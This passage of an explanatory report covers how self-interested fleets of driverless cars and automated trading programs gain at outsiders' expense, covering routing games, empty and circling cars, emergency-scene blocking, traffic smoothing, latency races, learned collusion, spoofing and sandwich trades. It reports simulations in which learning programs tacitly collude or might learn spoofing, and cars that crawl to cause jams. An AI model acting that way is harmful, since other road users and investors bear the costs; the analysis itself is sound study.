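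That last finding is less certain, because the researchers call their model of switching simplified and say the real behaviour is poorly understood. The main finding is better supported within the simulation. In the earlier version, the researchers report ten reruns at selected fleet shares, with statistically significant results. But a real operator could not predict everyone's choice exactly, so its advantage would be smaller. Jamróz and colleagues expect fleets to find more opportunities in real cities, because these have more routes, irregular traffic and less orderly drivers, but they acknowledge that new technology may give human drivers better information.

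### How outsiders respond

The two-road example can reproduce both results. Suppose now that outsiders don't adapt but split evenly between A and B out of habit, so A takes 15 minutes, B takes 20 and the average is 17.5. A self-interested fleet then takes over 100 of the 1,000 cars, leaving 450 outsiders on each road.

The fleet sends all its cars to A. A then carries 550 cars and takes 16 minutes, while B carries 450 and takes 19.5. The fleet's average trip falls from 17.5 minutes to 16, while the outsiders' average rises to 17.75. Outsiders on B save half a minute each, but those on A lose a minute. The fleet gains 150 minutes and the outsiders lose 225, a net loss of 75 minutes for all drivers together.

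The even split is the system optimum, so a fleet starting from it could only make the total worse. From other starting points, the same fleet can help. In the next table, the 900 outsiders stay split in the same proportions as the original 1,000 drivers, whatever the fleet does.

| Cars on A before the fleet | Fleet cars sent to A | Change in fleet's mean trip (minutes) | Change in outsiders' mean trip (minutes) | Change in total driver-minutes |
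|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | −6.30 | −0.07 | −693 |
| 400 | 100 | −3.60 | +0.12 | −252 |
| 500 | 100 | −1.50 | +0.25 | +75 |
| 600 | 80 | −0.12 | +0.16 | +132 |
| 667 | 50 | −0.08 | −0.17 | −158 |
| 800 | 0 | −2.40 | −1.12 | −1,248 |

The fleet gains in every row, but outsiders lose in only three. Moving a car from B to A delays each driver on A by twice as much time as it saves each driver on B, so extra cars on A hurt outsiders as a group if more than a third of them use it. The fleet chooses A as long as A is clearly faster, which it is until nearly two-thirds of drivers use it. Between those limits, the fleet's best road is also the one where it harms outsiders most. If A starts out overcrowded, the fleet avoids it for its own benefit, and everyone gains.

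Judging a fleet by total travel time can hide the losses of people outside it. In the row with 400 cars on A, the fleet saves 360 minutes and outsiders lose 108, so the total falls by 252 minutes. The operator could truthfully announce that it had reduced congestion in the city.

The fleet can harm outsiders even without the odd assumption that 450 people stay on B indefinitely when A is several minutes faster. Under the looser rule mentioned earlier, drivers tolerate a difference of up to two minutes, so a split of 600 on A and 400 on B can last. When the fleet of 100 arrives, A takes 17.4 minutes and B takes 18.8. That difference is too small to make any outsider switch, so the outsiders' loss of about ten seconds each becomes permanent.

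Jamróz and colleagues' human drivers are in a similar position. On their routes, the strict equilibrium would put about 755 of the 1,000 cars on A, and the optimum about 597. The standard formula for choices with varied tastes, applied to their default settings, gives roughly 670. A is then about three and a half minutes faster than B, which draws the fleet to A. At that point, one more car on A adds about 18 minutes in total to the other drivers' journeys there, while one fewer on B saves the drivers there only about five. Some people respond by moving to B, but those with a strong preference for A stay.

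This also explains why less biased drivers were harder to exploit. The less their tastes affect their choices, the closer those choices come to the strict equilibrium, where road A is no longer quicker for the fleet. On a two-road network, good live traffic information might therefore protect human drivers from a small fleet, but they would also lose the accidental benefit of being closer to the optimum.

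Whether a fleet harms outsiders also depends on the baseline. With the even split, outsiders take 17.75 minutes, which is worse than the 17.5 they took before but better than the 18.33 they would have taken at the strict equilibrium. Wan's baseline is traffic in which drivers have adapted perfectly, while Jamróz and colleagues use the imperfect traffic that existed before the fleet arrived. The second baseline is the one that shows whether the fleet has made a resident's commute longer.

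### Outsiders with nowhere else to go

Full adaptation protects outsiders only if they have another road. For example, suppose two identical roads each take 5 minutes to drive, plus one minute for every 50 cars. A thousand drivers can use either road, while 500 local people can use only the second. If the thousand choose independently, 750 take the first road and 250 join the locals on the second. Every trip then takes 20 minutes, which is also the lowest possible average.

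If one self-interested operator controls all thousand cars, it moves another 125 to the second road, because this eases congestion for its own cars on the first and much of the resulting delay falls on the locals.

| | Independent drivers | One self-interested fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Trip on the first road (minutes) | 20 | 17.5 |
| Trip on the second road (minutes) | 20 | 22.5 |
| Mean trip of the thousand (minutes) | 20 | 19.375 |
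| Local people's trip (minutes) | 20 | 22.5 |
| Total for all 1,500 drivers (minutes) | 30,000 | 30,625 |

The fleet gains 625 minutes and the locals lose 1,250. On roads A and B, the fleet helped outsiders by using the slower road, but here the same behaviour adds traffic that the locals cannot avoid. A fleet of at most 500 cars would do no harm in this example, because the remaining independent drivers would move to the first road and keep the two travel times equal.

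Computer scientists measure the damage with the price of collusion, which is the total delay at the worst equilibrium with coordinated groups divided by the total delay when everyone chooses independently. In the example it is 30,625/30,000, or about 1.02. A value above 1 means coordination has made traffic worse overall, even though each group tried only to reduce its own delay.

In *The Price of Collusion in Series-Parallel Networks*, Bhaskar, Fleischer and Huang (2010) proved that the price of collusion never exceeds 1 in networks with one origin and one destination that can be built by repeatedly joining roads end to end or side by side. The result holds when delays never fall as traffic grows and rise at a steady or increasing rate. It covers total delay, so it does not guarantee that each outsider gains. The researchers also point out that the price can exceed 1 in networks with several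 origins and destinations, even if every delay rises linearly with traffic.

The effect of creating a larger fleet also depends on whether its cars already belonged to fleets. *Collusion in Atomic Splittable Routing Games* (Huang, 2013) covers mergers between groups that may already control many cars each. Such a merger always reduces total delay if delays rise linearly with traffic and the network meets a condition that Huang calls "well-designed". Otherwise, it can increase total delay. A city deciding whether to let two taxi companies merge therefore faces a different question from one deciding whether to let the first company start.

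A fleet can even hurt itself by coordinating. Wan cites an example from earlier work with two groups of travellers who have different origins and destinations. When one group began to coordinate, its members ended up worse off on average, and so did travellers as a whole. This happened because of how the outsiders responded, even though each side was doing the best it could given what the other did.

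Real cities have thousands of origins and destinations. Battifarano and Qian found that, on such networks, a small self-interested fleet can raise total travel cost, while one above a critical size lowers it. They calculated that the fleet would have to make up at least 33 per cent of vehicles on a network of Sioux Falls, in South Dakota, and 83 per cent on one of Pittsburgh to bring traffic to the system optimum without a subsidy. In the Pittsburgh solution, the fleet's cars gathered on highways and major roads, and most pairs of origins and destinations had either only fleet cars or only independent drivers.

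The gap between 33 and 83 per cent is a good reason not to assume that a fleet size that is safe in one city is safe in another. The Pittsburgh figure also makes it hard to argue that driverless taxis will cure congestion once there are enough of them, because a self-interested fleet might make traffic worse before it reaches that share.

### Rival fleets

Outsiders can belong to other fleets, and a company may gain at a rival's expense by coordinating its own cars less. *Strategic decentralization in binary choice composite congestion games* (Wan, 2015) models a fleet on a two-road network that can split into teams, each minimising its own travel time. The fleet's goal is still to minimise the total travel time of all its teams.

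For example, two fleets of 500 cars share roads A and B. Each puts 278 cars on A and 222 on B, and averages 17.59 minutes per trip. The first fleet then splits into two teams of 250. A smaller team has fewer of its own cars to delay, so each team puts about 167 on A, for a total of 333. The second fleet responds by cutting its cars on A to 250.

| | Two whole fleets | First fleet split into two teams |
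|---|---|---|
| First fleet's mean trip (minutes) | 17.59 | 17.50 |
| Second fleet's mean trip (minutes) | 17.59 | 17.92 |
| Mean of all trips (minutes) | 17.59 | 17.71 |

The first fleet saves about six seconds per car, and the second loses about 19. Wan proved that on two such roads, splitting a fleet in this way never shortens anyone else's travel time or the total, and may lengthen both. Splitting gives the fleet the same advantage as choosing its routes first and making everyone else respond. A regulator who broke up a large operator to protect other road users could therefore slow them down, at least where only the choice of road matters.

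## What have driverless cars cost or given other road users in practice?

The models in the previous section concern which road a fleet takes, but hardly any of the public evidence on driverless taxis is about that. Most of it concerns miles driven without passengers, blocked streets, emergency scenes and crashes. A taxi may block a street because its operator is saving money or time at other people's expense, because its software misread the scene, or because it could not determine what was safe. The cause makes little difference to a driver stuck behind it, but only the first is neglect in the sense used here. Giving the fleet a better objective would not by itself enable a car to recognise a road flare, for example.

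### Miles without a passenger

California requires companies that carry passengers in driverless cars to report their mileage. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, May 2026) uses these reports to analyse the 86.3 million miles that Waymo's cars drove in the state between August 2023 and December 2025. Passengers were on board for 53.6 per cent of that distance. The cars drove the other 40 million miles on the way to a pick-up or while waiting for a ride request.

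The service became more efficient. Passengers were on board for only 36 per cent of the miles in the first month, and for 55 to 57 per cent from mid-2025, when the improvement stalled. Empty driving per trip fell from about 5.1 miles to 2.8. Pick-up journeys slowly shrank as a share of the total, probably because a larger fleet with more riders is spread more evenly over the city. The share driven while waiting for requests showed no clear trend. The number of trips grew by about 15 per cent a month on average, so total empty miles rose even though there were fewer per trip.

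Ordinary ride-hailing is not much better, since earlier research cited by Abdelhalim found that more than 40 per cent of its driving was empty. A Waymo ride that replaces an Uber ride therefore leaves empty driving roughly unchanged, while one that replaces a bus journey or a walk adds to traffic. The mileage reports don't show which trips the rides replaced.

Streetsblog California (2026) argues that a company that controls a whole fleet should be able to plan routes that avoid much of this waste. That is fair, but any system involves some empty driving between passengers. The operator also pays for every empty mile, so up to a point it shares other motorists' interest in reducing them.

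*The autonomous vehicle parking problem* (Millard-Ball, 2019) put the running cost of a private electric car at 13 cents per kilometre, so 2.8 empty miles would cost less than 60 cents. A robotaxi may well cost more to run, but an operator could still easily find it worthwhile to send an empty car a few miles to spare a rider a few minutes, and its calculation would leave out the drivers delayed on the way. That part of the empty mileage would be neglect of other road users, but the mileage totals cannot show how large it is.

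### When a traffic jam is cheaper than a parking space

Millard-Ball mainly studied the incentive for empty driverless cars to crawl, which is worse for other road users than indifference. An empty car doesn't need to arrive quickly. If its owner doesn't need it for three hours, the owner cares about the cost per hour, not per kilometre. Crawling costs more per kilometre than driving at normal speed, but an hour of it costs very little because the car covers so few kilometres.

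| Way of waiting in downtown San Francisco | Cost per hour | Cost of three hours |
|---|---|---|
| Paid parking, on average | $2.94 | $8.82 |
| Circling at 14 km/h, the average on main streets in the afternoon peak | $1.98 | $5.94 |
| Circling at 2 km/h | $0.48 | $1.44 |
| Circling at 0.5 km/h, close to gridlock | $0.29 | $0.87 |

Even at ordinary speeds, letting an empty driverless car circle costs its owner less than the average parking fee. If a jam slows traffic from 14 km/h to 2 km/h, the cost of circling falls by three-quarters, saving the owner $1.50 an hour. A motorist with 500 metres to go then needs 15 minutes instead of about two.

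Millard-Ball simulated empty cars on a map of downtown San Francisco to see whether they could produce such a jam without communicating. At each junction, a car turned onto the slowest street available, unless that street was crowded and at a complete standstill. With 4,000 cars, their speed fell below 2 km/h. That is fewer than 15 per cent of the number of cars parked downtown at the busiest time. Cars that turned at random went about 5 km/h faster. The simulation contained no other traffic, so the empty cars caused all the congestion.

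Millard-Ball then assigned every car trip to downtown its cheapest option. About 40 per cent of the cars circled, and about as many kept the free parking they already had. The rest drove to free street spaces or went home. The choice depended heavily on speed. At 14 km/h, only 6 per cent circled and most of the others looked for free street parking instead. Millard-Ball also points out that a car could slow down by leaving large gaps or showing "exaggerated courtesy" to pedestrians and cyclists, which an observer might mistake for consideration.

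These cars were privately owned. A taxi fleet has less to gain from a traffic jam, because its idle cars would save a little money but its busy cars would be stuck in the same streets with paying passengers. Millard-Ball accepts that shared fleets would reduce the problem, but expects them to circle or look for free parking in quiet hours, when a fleet large enough for rush hour has more cars than it needs.

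Waymo's cars have used free street parking in Westchester and circled empty in Atlanta, plausibly because this saved the operator money or time. Nobody appears to have documented a fleet that seeks out congestion. Mileage totals would probably not reveal one, since a car crawling at 2 km/h covers little more than a mile in an hour. An investigator would need the speeds and positions of empty cars, but California publishes monthly totals, and the operators have had much of the remaining detail redacted as confidential.

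### Blocked streets and emergency scenes

The most serious complaints come from the emergency services. On 8 July 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road-safety regulator, wrote to the developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. Some had failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. The letter contains no count of incidents or rate per mile, so we can't tell from it whether driverless cars get in the way more often than human drivers do.

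First responders in San Francisco also complained that driverless cars blocked their routes and delayed their responses, and a member of the city's governing board proposed fines, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). In November, Woodard (2026), in *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By*, described a video of a Waymo car trying to get around police cars that were deliberately holding back traffic.

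A human driver who did that would look impatient or reckless. With a driverless car, it is at least as likely that the software misclassified the police as slow vehicles to overtake. NHTSA diagnosed a "functional insufficiency", meaning that the cars cannot reliably detect and respond to such situations. It also rejected the idea that emergencies are rare edge cases. On that account, these are technical failures, and an operator gains nothing when its taxi blocks an ambulance.

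The objective may still affect how long a failure lasts. A company has a limited number of engineers, and if it tracks riders' complaints but not ambulance delays, it will tend to fix awkward pick-up points first. NHTSA told developers to direct resources to the problem immediately, which suggests it thought their priorities were partly to blame. An honest mistake can become neglect if the operator leaves it unfixed because the harm falls on other people.

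A cautious driverless car can also block a street. Markey (2026), a US senator, wrote to NHTSA in March that driverless-car companies rely on remote staff to guide vehicles through difficult or uncertain situations, and that their standards for those staff vary widely. Requesting remote guidance is often the right response in these situations, but a car that stops in a traffic lane until it gets a reply delays the people behind it.

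A fleet can multiply this problem because its cars run the same software. If a power cut put out the traffic lights across a district, hundreds of human drivers would respond in different ways, some of them badly. Hundreds of cars running one program might all stop and ask for help within a few minutes, making more requests than the staff could handle. Stopping would be reasonably cautious, but how long the cars stayed there would depend on how many people the company had on shift. A smaller team saves the company wages every day, but when many cars need help at once, much of the disruption falls on other road users.

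### Pushing in, and crashing less

An operator can gain directly from assertive driving, because a car that goes first finishes its trip sooner. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* gives an idea of how much priority a car can win this way. Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which 50 licensed drivers in New York met an automated car at a virtual four-way junction with yield signs. The car matched its speed to the driver's, so that both arrived at about the same time. The counts below combine the trials from all the junction layouts.

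| Behaviour of the automated car | Trials in which it crossed first |
|---|---|
| Always yields before crossing | 48 of 199 (24%) |
| Imitates human drivers | 84 of 200 (42%) |
| Never yields | 185 of 195 (95%) |

The car that never yielded crossed first in 70 of the 74 simulator trials in which the layout gave the human driver the right of way. Like the leader in the games described earlier, it visibly committed itself first, so the driver could only choose between waiting and a collision. Drivers gave way even though they risked nothing in a simulator by refusing.

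Broaddus and colleagues cite earlier research on real driverless cars, which sometimes failed to yield when they should have and sometimes failed to move when another driver had yielded to them. The first fault could come from favouring the passenger, but the second is hard to explain that way because it wastes the passenger's time too. These faults don't establish that any company has tuned its cars to push in.

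The record on crashes looks better. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, reports that Waymo cites data showing its cars are significantly less likely than human drivers to cause crashes with serious injuries. The same article summarises a CNN investigation that found disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Both accounts can be true. If Waymo's figures hold up, fewer serious crashes may be the biggest benefit other road users have had from driverless taxis, because bad drivers injure pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars too. Measuring how much they benefit would require counting their injuries separately from those of the taxi's passengers. Crash statistics also leave out close calls, so data on those would have to come from another source.

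The reward described earlier, with a heavy penalty for collisions and none for delaying others, would be likely to produce both a good crash record and blocked lanes. After a serious crash, an operator can face lawsuits and lose its permit and reputation, while a blocked lane usually has very little effect on it. Waymo's real objective may be quite different, and NHTSA's diagnosis of the emergency incidents would hold whatever the reward.

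### Going slower than the road allows

Some researchers have instead built cars to help the drivers around them. Dense motorway traffic tends to form stop-and-go waves, also known as phantom jams. One driver brakes a little, the next reacts late and brakes harder, and some way back a car stops even though there is no accident or roadworks. Drivers then speed up and meet the next wave. The repeated braking and accelerating wastes fuel and makes collisions more likely.

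A car can damp the wave by slowing down before it has to. According to *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026), the usual method is for controlled vehicles to "proactively reduce speed and increase headway", the distance to the vehicle in front. Suppose the car ahead alternates between 20 seconds at 15 metres per second and 20 seconds at 5. A driver following closely has to copy every change, but a controlled car could hold a steady 10 metres per second, falling 100 metres behind during each fast spell and closing the gap during each slow one. Both cars cover 400 metres every 40 seconds, but the drivers behind the controlled car follow a vehicle moving at a constant speed.

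For half of that time, the controlled car drives slower than the road allows. Its passenger may wonder why it doesn't close the gap ahead. Drivers in other lanes may move into the gap, and the car then has to drop back further to restore it. A program that rewarded only the car's own progress would close the gap at once.

A controlled car can give up more speed than in this example. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Adaptive Speed Controllers in Mixed Autonomy Condition*, Wang, Nick Zinat Matin and Delle Monache (2024) simulated one controlled car in highway traffic, which they modelled with equations much like those for a fluid. The car's average speed fell by 27 per cent, while the average speed of the traffic rose by 17 per cent. The car slowed down and left a stretch of lighter traffic ahead of it, where the traffic wave died out.

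That result depended on the reward, which combined the flow of traffic, the car's own speed and the evenness of speeds along the road. When the researchers put nine-tenths of the weight on flow and none on the car's own speed, the car drove about 10 per cent slower than it would have with no control, and the average speed of the traffic fell by about 26 per cent. Flow fell too, so a car that drives more slowly does not necessarily help the traffic behind it.

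### The test near Nashville

The first physical demonstration, described in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017), took place on a circular single-lane track 260 metres long. About 20 people drove round it until stop-and-go waves formed, and one controlled car then smoothed them out. In one of the experiments a human driver did the smoothing, so the method depends more on driving style than on advanced automation. *Enabling Mixed Autonomy Traffic Control* (Nice, Bunting and colleagues, 2023) cites an energy saving of up to 40 per cent from this work, but drivers on the track could not change lanes, join or leave.

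The largest test on a public road took place on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, from 14 to 18 November 2022. It was part of a project that aimed, according to its final report, *CIRCLES*, to reduce fuel consumption for all vehicles in traffic, not only the controlled ones. The report mentions studies in which ordinary adaptive cruise control had negative effects, and it describes attention to the rest of the traffic as the project's main difference from existing technology.

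*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-layer system for 100 ordinary Nissans, Toyotas and Cadillacs that researchers fitted with extra electronics. A central speed planner estimated the state of the traffic and sent target speeds to the cars over the mobile phone network. Its commercial traffic feed ran about three minutes late and averaged speeds over stretches of roughly half a mile, so the planner filled in the detail with reports that the fleet's own cars sent every second. In each car, a second program combined the target speed with what the sensors detected nearby and took over from the standard cruise control. A human driver sat behind the wheel and switched the system on and off.

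One of these in-car programs shows how the designers kept smoothing from overriding safety. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, had it compute three accelerations at every moment and obey the lowest:

acceleration = min(a_safe, a_target, a_anticipate)

The first, a_safe, keeps the car slow enough to stop in time even if the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can. The second steers the car towards the target speed. If the speed planner is unavailable, the target is the average speed of the vehicle ahead over roughly one wave, plus a little extra if the gap has grown too large. In the example above, that average would be 10 metres per second. The third makes the car respond early and gently when the vehicle ahead changes speed. Safety takes priority over smoothness, so the car may drive below its target speed but never above the safe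 limit.

Hayat and colleagues ran this program in a single Toyota during one morning rush hour, in one of the road's four lanes. Cameras along the highway recorded every vehicle's movements. The variance of speeds, a measure of how much they fluctuate, was 50 per cent lower over the 1.4 kilometres behind the Toyota than among the cars in front of it. The effect was strongest within the first 200 to 400 metres, and waves reappeared about 600 metres behind it.

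That result is encouraging, given that ordinary drivers could overtake the car or cut in, but it comes from one car on one morning. It was compared with the cars in front, which passed through the same stretch slightly earlier, and the wave might have weakened by itself in between. A smoother ride should save fuel, but variance is not a direct measure of fuel use or travel time.

Nice and colleagues report that the fleet covered 22,752 miles in 1,022 hours. On the Friday, the cars made up an estimated 2.0 to 2.7 per cent of all traffic, or up to 3.6 per cent of the traffic in the three lanes they used. At most 58 cars were controlling their speed at once. Spread evenly over those lanes along the five-mile test stretch, 58 cars would be about 400 metres apart, close enough to be within the range where the single Toyota had a clear effect. If the effects of separate cars add up, a fleet making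 up 2 or 3 per cent of traffic might therefore be enough to calm a whole road.

Nice and colleagues evaluated the equipment, not the effectiveness of the control programs, and they list the test's short duration as a limitation. The researchers also ran dozens of software versions during the week, which makes it harder to attribute any change in traffic to a particular version.

The equipment cost less than 3 per cent of each car's retail price, and Lee and colleagues note that designers can choose any objective for the planner. A taxi company could probably afford to smooth traffic, but it might not want to. The drivers near Nashville were circling a stretch of motorway for the experiment, so they lost nothing by travelling more slowly, while a taxi company would have to explain to a paying passenger why the car was holding back when the road ahead was clear.

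## How do trading programs gain from investors outside their control?

A trading firm's programs are a fleet, usually run to maximise the firm's profit, and the outsiders are the other investors in the market. Some of these investors trade for themselves, but much of the money belongs to savers whose pension funds trade for them and who seldom know what a trade cost. Often the firm simply gains what outsiders lose, but some practices also waste resources or make prices less useful.

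### The order book

Most exchanges keep an order book, a list of standing orders to buy or sell each share. Each order includes a quantity and the worst price its sender will accept. The highest price anyone will pay is the bid, the lowest price anyone will accept is the offer, and the gap between them is the spread. An investor who wants to trade immediately buys at the offer or sells at the bid. If several orders have the same price, the oldest trades first.

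A market maker is a firm that keeps orders both to buy and to sell a share. If it bids £10.00 and offers £10.01, it earns a penny whenever one investor sells it a share and another buys one from it. By the late 2000s, high-frequency trading firms had taken over this business on most exchanges, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026). Their programs revise their orders many times a second.

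### Races to trade on stale prices

Now suppose share-index futures jump in Chicago, and every fast program can work out that the share is worth £10.04. The market maker's offer to sell 1,000 shares at £10.01 is out of date, or stale. The market maker's program sends a cancellation while nine rival programs send orders to buy. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so even if all ten firms are equally fast, the cancellation has only a one-in-ten chance of being processed first. Otherwise a rival buys the shares and gains £30 at the market maker's expense.

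The fastest trader profited without knowing more than the market maker. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) blamed the design of the exchange, which rewards whoever acts first on news that everybody has.

The market maker has to recover the loss. If it loses £30 this way once for every 30 ordinary trades of 1,000 shares, it must earn an extra £1 on each of those trades, which it does by widening the spread. A pension fund that trades with the market maker pays this wider spread, even though it took no part in the race. A fund that leaves its own orders in the book can also lose directly, because it is too slow to cancel them.

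Ordinary market data leave out failed attempts to trade or cancel, so researchers can see the winner of a race but not the losers. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used a complete record of messages to and from the London Stock Exchange, which Britain's financial regulator obtained using its legal powers. The record contained about 2.2 billion messages, covering the 350 largest listed companies on 43 trading days between August and October 2015. The study counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same share at the same price almost simultaneously, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

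| Finding | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Races per day in each of the 100 largest companies' shares | 537 |
| Most common winning margin | 5 to 10 millionths of a second |
| Share of trading volume that took place in races (100 largest companies) | 22% |
| Average value of a race | About £2 |
| Share of races won by the top six firms | 82% |
| Race profits per £1 million of trading outside races | £53 |

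In about 4 per cent of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after the first loser's but was processed first because of small random delays in the exchange's computers. The top six firms did about 80 per cent of the buying and selling against standing orders in races but had posted only 42 per cent of the standing orders that were filled, so on balance they were trading against slower participants' out-of-date prices.

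Aquilina and colleagues estimated that ending the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17 per cent. Extending this to stock markets worldwide, they put the saving at about $5 billion a year, or between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion depending on how long a race is allowed to last. That is a lot of money for a few firms, but each saver loses very little. If a pension fund sold and replaced half of a saver's £100,000 in shares each year, the cost at the London rate would be about £5. The researchers say households needn't worry about it when planning their savings. The worldwide figure is a rough guide, because the data are 11 years old and come from one exchange.

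The £30 in the example is a transfer, but the firms spend real resources trying to win it. They pay for microwave links, undersea cables, space next to the exchange and engineers who could be doing other work. A firm that becomes a microsecond faster wins races from its rivals, who then have to match its spending or lose. If competition pushed this spending up to the value of the prize, the whole transfer would be wasted. Since six firms win most of the races, some of it probably remains profit. A wider spread also does harm when it deters trades that would have benefited both sides.

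There is good evidence that fast trading narrows spreads and improves prices, as its defenders say. Aldridge cites research in which trading programs narrowed spreads and made quoted prices more informative, and fast traders pushed prices towards their lasting values. Aquilina and colleagues agree that electronic trading has made markets cheaper on the whole, although most of the improvement came before the late 2000s. These are reasons to keep the programs, but the benefits don't depend on the races. A market maker that no longer risked losing money on stale orders could quote a narrower spread.

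### Programs that learn to hold back

Programs can also gain by competing less. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which two programs trade a new asset each round, such as an option about to expire, and are given its true value. Other traders place random orders, and some investors ignore news and buy more when the price is low. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total of the programs' orders and the random ones, but not who sent them.

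Suppose such assets are worth £100 on average, but the programs know that this one is worth £112. Each 1,000 units they buy raises the price by £1.

| | Units each program buys | Price | Profit of each program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4,000 | £108 | £16,000 |
| Both hold back | 3,000 | £106 | £18,000 |
| One breaks ranks | 4,500 and 3,000 | £107.50 | £20,250 and £13,500 |

Both do better by holding back, but each is tempted to buy more while the other doesn't. The programs in the simulation had no means of communicating, and each one's reward was its own profit. For every situation and order size, a program kept a score, which it updated after each trade:

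new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × (profit just made + 0.95 × best score in the next situation)

At first, the trading program placed many orders at random. It then increasingly chose the order size with the highest score for the situation, which consisted of the asset's value and the previous round's value and price.

The programs learned to hold back in two ways. The first occurred in markets with few random orders and many investors who ignored news, where the last price showed fairly clearly whether anyone had traded heavily. The programs held back after a moderate price move and traded aggressively after a large one. A program that traded heavily would therefore gain once and then face aggressive trading from the others. Averaged over 1,000 runs, profits in one such market settled about 10 per cent above the competitive level, which was about three-quarters of the way to the profits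 of a perfect cartel.

Dou and colleagues tested this explanation by adding an unexpected order to the random ones after the programs had finished learning. An order equal to 0.25 per cent of a program's usual trade had no effect on the next round. Orders of 2.5 to 15 per cent all set off similarly aggressive trading, some of which lasted into a second round. When the researchers removed the previous price from the programs' inputs, the extra profit disappeared.

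The second route appeared when random orders made the price too noisy to reveal what the other program had done. A large purchase loses heavily if random buying pushes up the price at the same moment. The program then gives large orders a low score and stops placing them, so nothing corrects the score. A lucky large order gets too high a score, but the program keeps repeating it until more typical results bring the score down. Both programs therefore come to favour small orders. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", in contrast to the "artificial intelligence" of the first route.

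In the worked example, holding back earns the programs an extra £4,000 between them, which is a transfer from whoever sells to them. The real harm is that the price stops at £106 instead of £108 when the asset is worth £112, which gives worse information to anyone who uses the price to decide how much to invest or insure. Dou and colleagues found larger pricing errors under both routes, but nobody in their model makes such decisions, so it can't show how much harm the errors do. The programs still move the price closer to the asset's true value than it would be without them, but they earn more by moving it less.

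Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that nobody can collude without an agreement. Dou and colleagues instead define collusion by behaviour. Traders collude if they earn more than they would by competing and each could briefly gain at the others' expense by deviating. They acknowledge that the second route may not count as collusion under a stricter definition in earlier research. The label doesn't change what other people lose, but it matters in law because competition authorities look for communication or shared intent, and these programs had neither.

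This is much less certain to happen in a real market. The simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle, with the same programs competing under rules that never changed. Firms train trading programs in simulated markets, but these are unlikely to contain their rivals' actual software. Holding back was also less profitable when there were more competitors. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025), a program trained to compete directly with another market maker took much of the business and narrowed the average spread.

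Researchers are still working out when each result applies. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) simulates programs that must each sell a large holding by a deadline. A program that has nearly finished selling has less to gain from ending the collusion, and its rival has less time to respond. The evidence for learned collusion among trading programs still comes mainly from simulations like these.

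### Misleading orders and sandwich trades

Spoofing is the trick, mentioned earlier, of posting large orders only to cancel them. If a program's fake orders to buy raise the bid from £10.00 to £10.02 and it then sells 10,000 shares, it gains £200, and the buyers lose £200 when the price falls back. That £200 is a transfer, but market makers who can't trust the order book also widen their spreads to protect themselves, which raises trading costs for everyone else.

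The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 bans spoofing on American futures markets and defines it as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it trades. A program trained by reinforcement learning might learn the same tactic if it were rewarded only for profit. Prosecutors would then struggle to show that anyone had intended it.

On a blockchain, a public ledger maintained by many computers, a program can exploit an order without deceiving anyone. Orders are often visible before they take effect, and whoever assembles the next block of transactions decides their sequence. Aldridge describes the profits from this control as an institutionalised form of front-running, which means trading ahead of an order known to be coming.

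The best-known version is the sandwich trade. Many blockchain exchanges have a pool of dollars and tokens instead of an order book. In a common design, the number of dollars multiplied by the number of tokens must stay the same after every trade, so each purchase raises the token's price. Ignoring fees, suppose a pool holds $1,000,000 and 1,000 tokens, and an investor sends an order to spend $10,000. A program detects the order, buys just before it and sells just after.

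| Step | Dollars in pool | Tokens in pool | What the trader pays and gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program buys | 1,020,000 | 980.39 | Pays $20,000 for 19.61 tokens |
| Investor buys | 1,030,000 | 970.87 | Pays $10,000 for 9.52 tokens |
| Program sells | 1,009,610 | 990.48 | Gets $20,390 for 19.61 tokens |

Without the program, the investor would have received 9.90 tokens, at an average of $1,010 each instead of $1,051. The missing 0.38 tokens are worth about $390 at the final price, and the program gained exactly that amount. The investor can set a price limit, which restricts how far the program can push up the price but makes the order more likely to fail.

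The $390 is a transfer, though programs also use computing power to compete for such trades, and investors may avoid a market where they expect to be exploited. The usual defence of fast trading, that it adds information to prices, doesn't apply here, because the final price is $1,019, against $1,020 if the investor had traded alone. Programs that buy a token where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive are easier to defend, because they bring prices on different exchanges into line.

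### Auctions at short, fixed intervals

Races and sandwich trades both depend on one order going ahead of another. Budish and colleagues proposed ending the races by replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, for example every tenth of a second. The exchange would collect sealed orders during each interval, find the price at which supply meets demand, and carry out all trades at that price.

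In the earlier example, the market maker would usually have time to cancel its stale offer at £10.01 before the next auction. If it didn't, the nine rivals would have to bid against one another for its 1,000 shares. They all know that a share is worth £10.04, so they would push the price to about that level, and the market maker would lose almost nothing. Being a few microseconds faster would help only if the news broke just before the interval ended.

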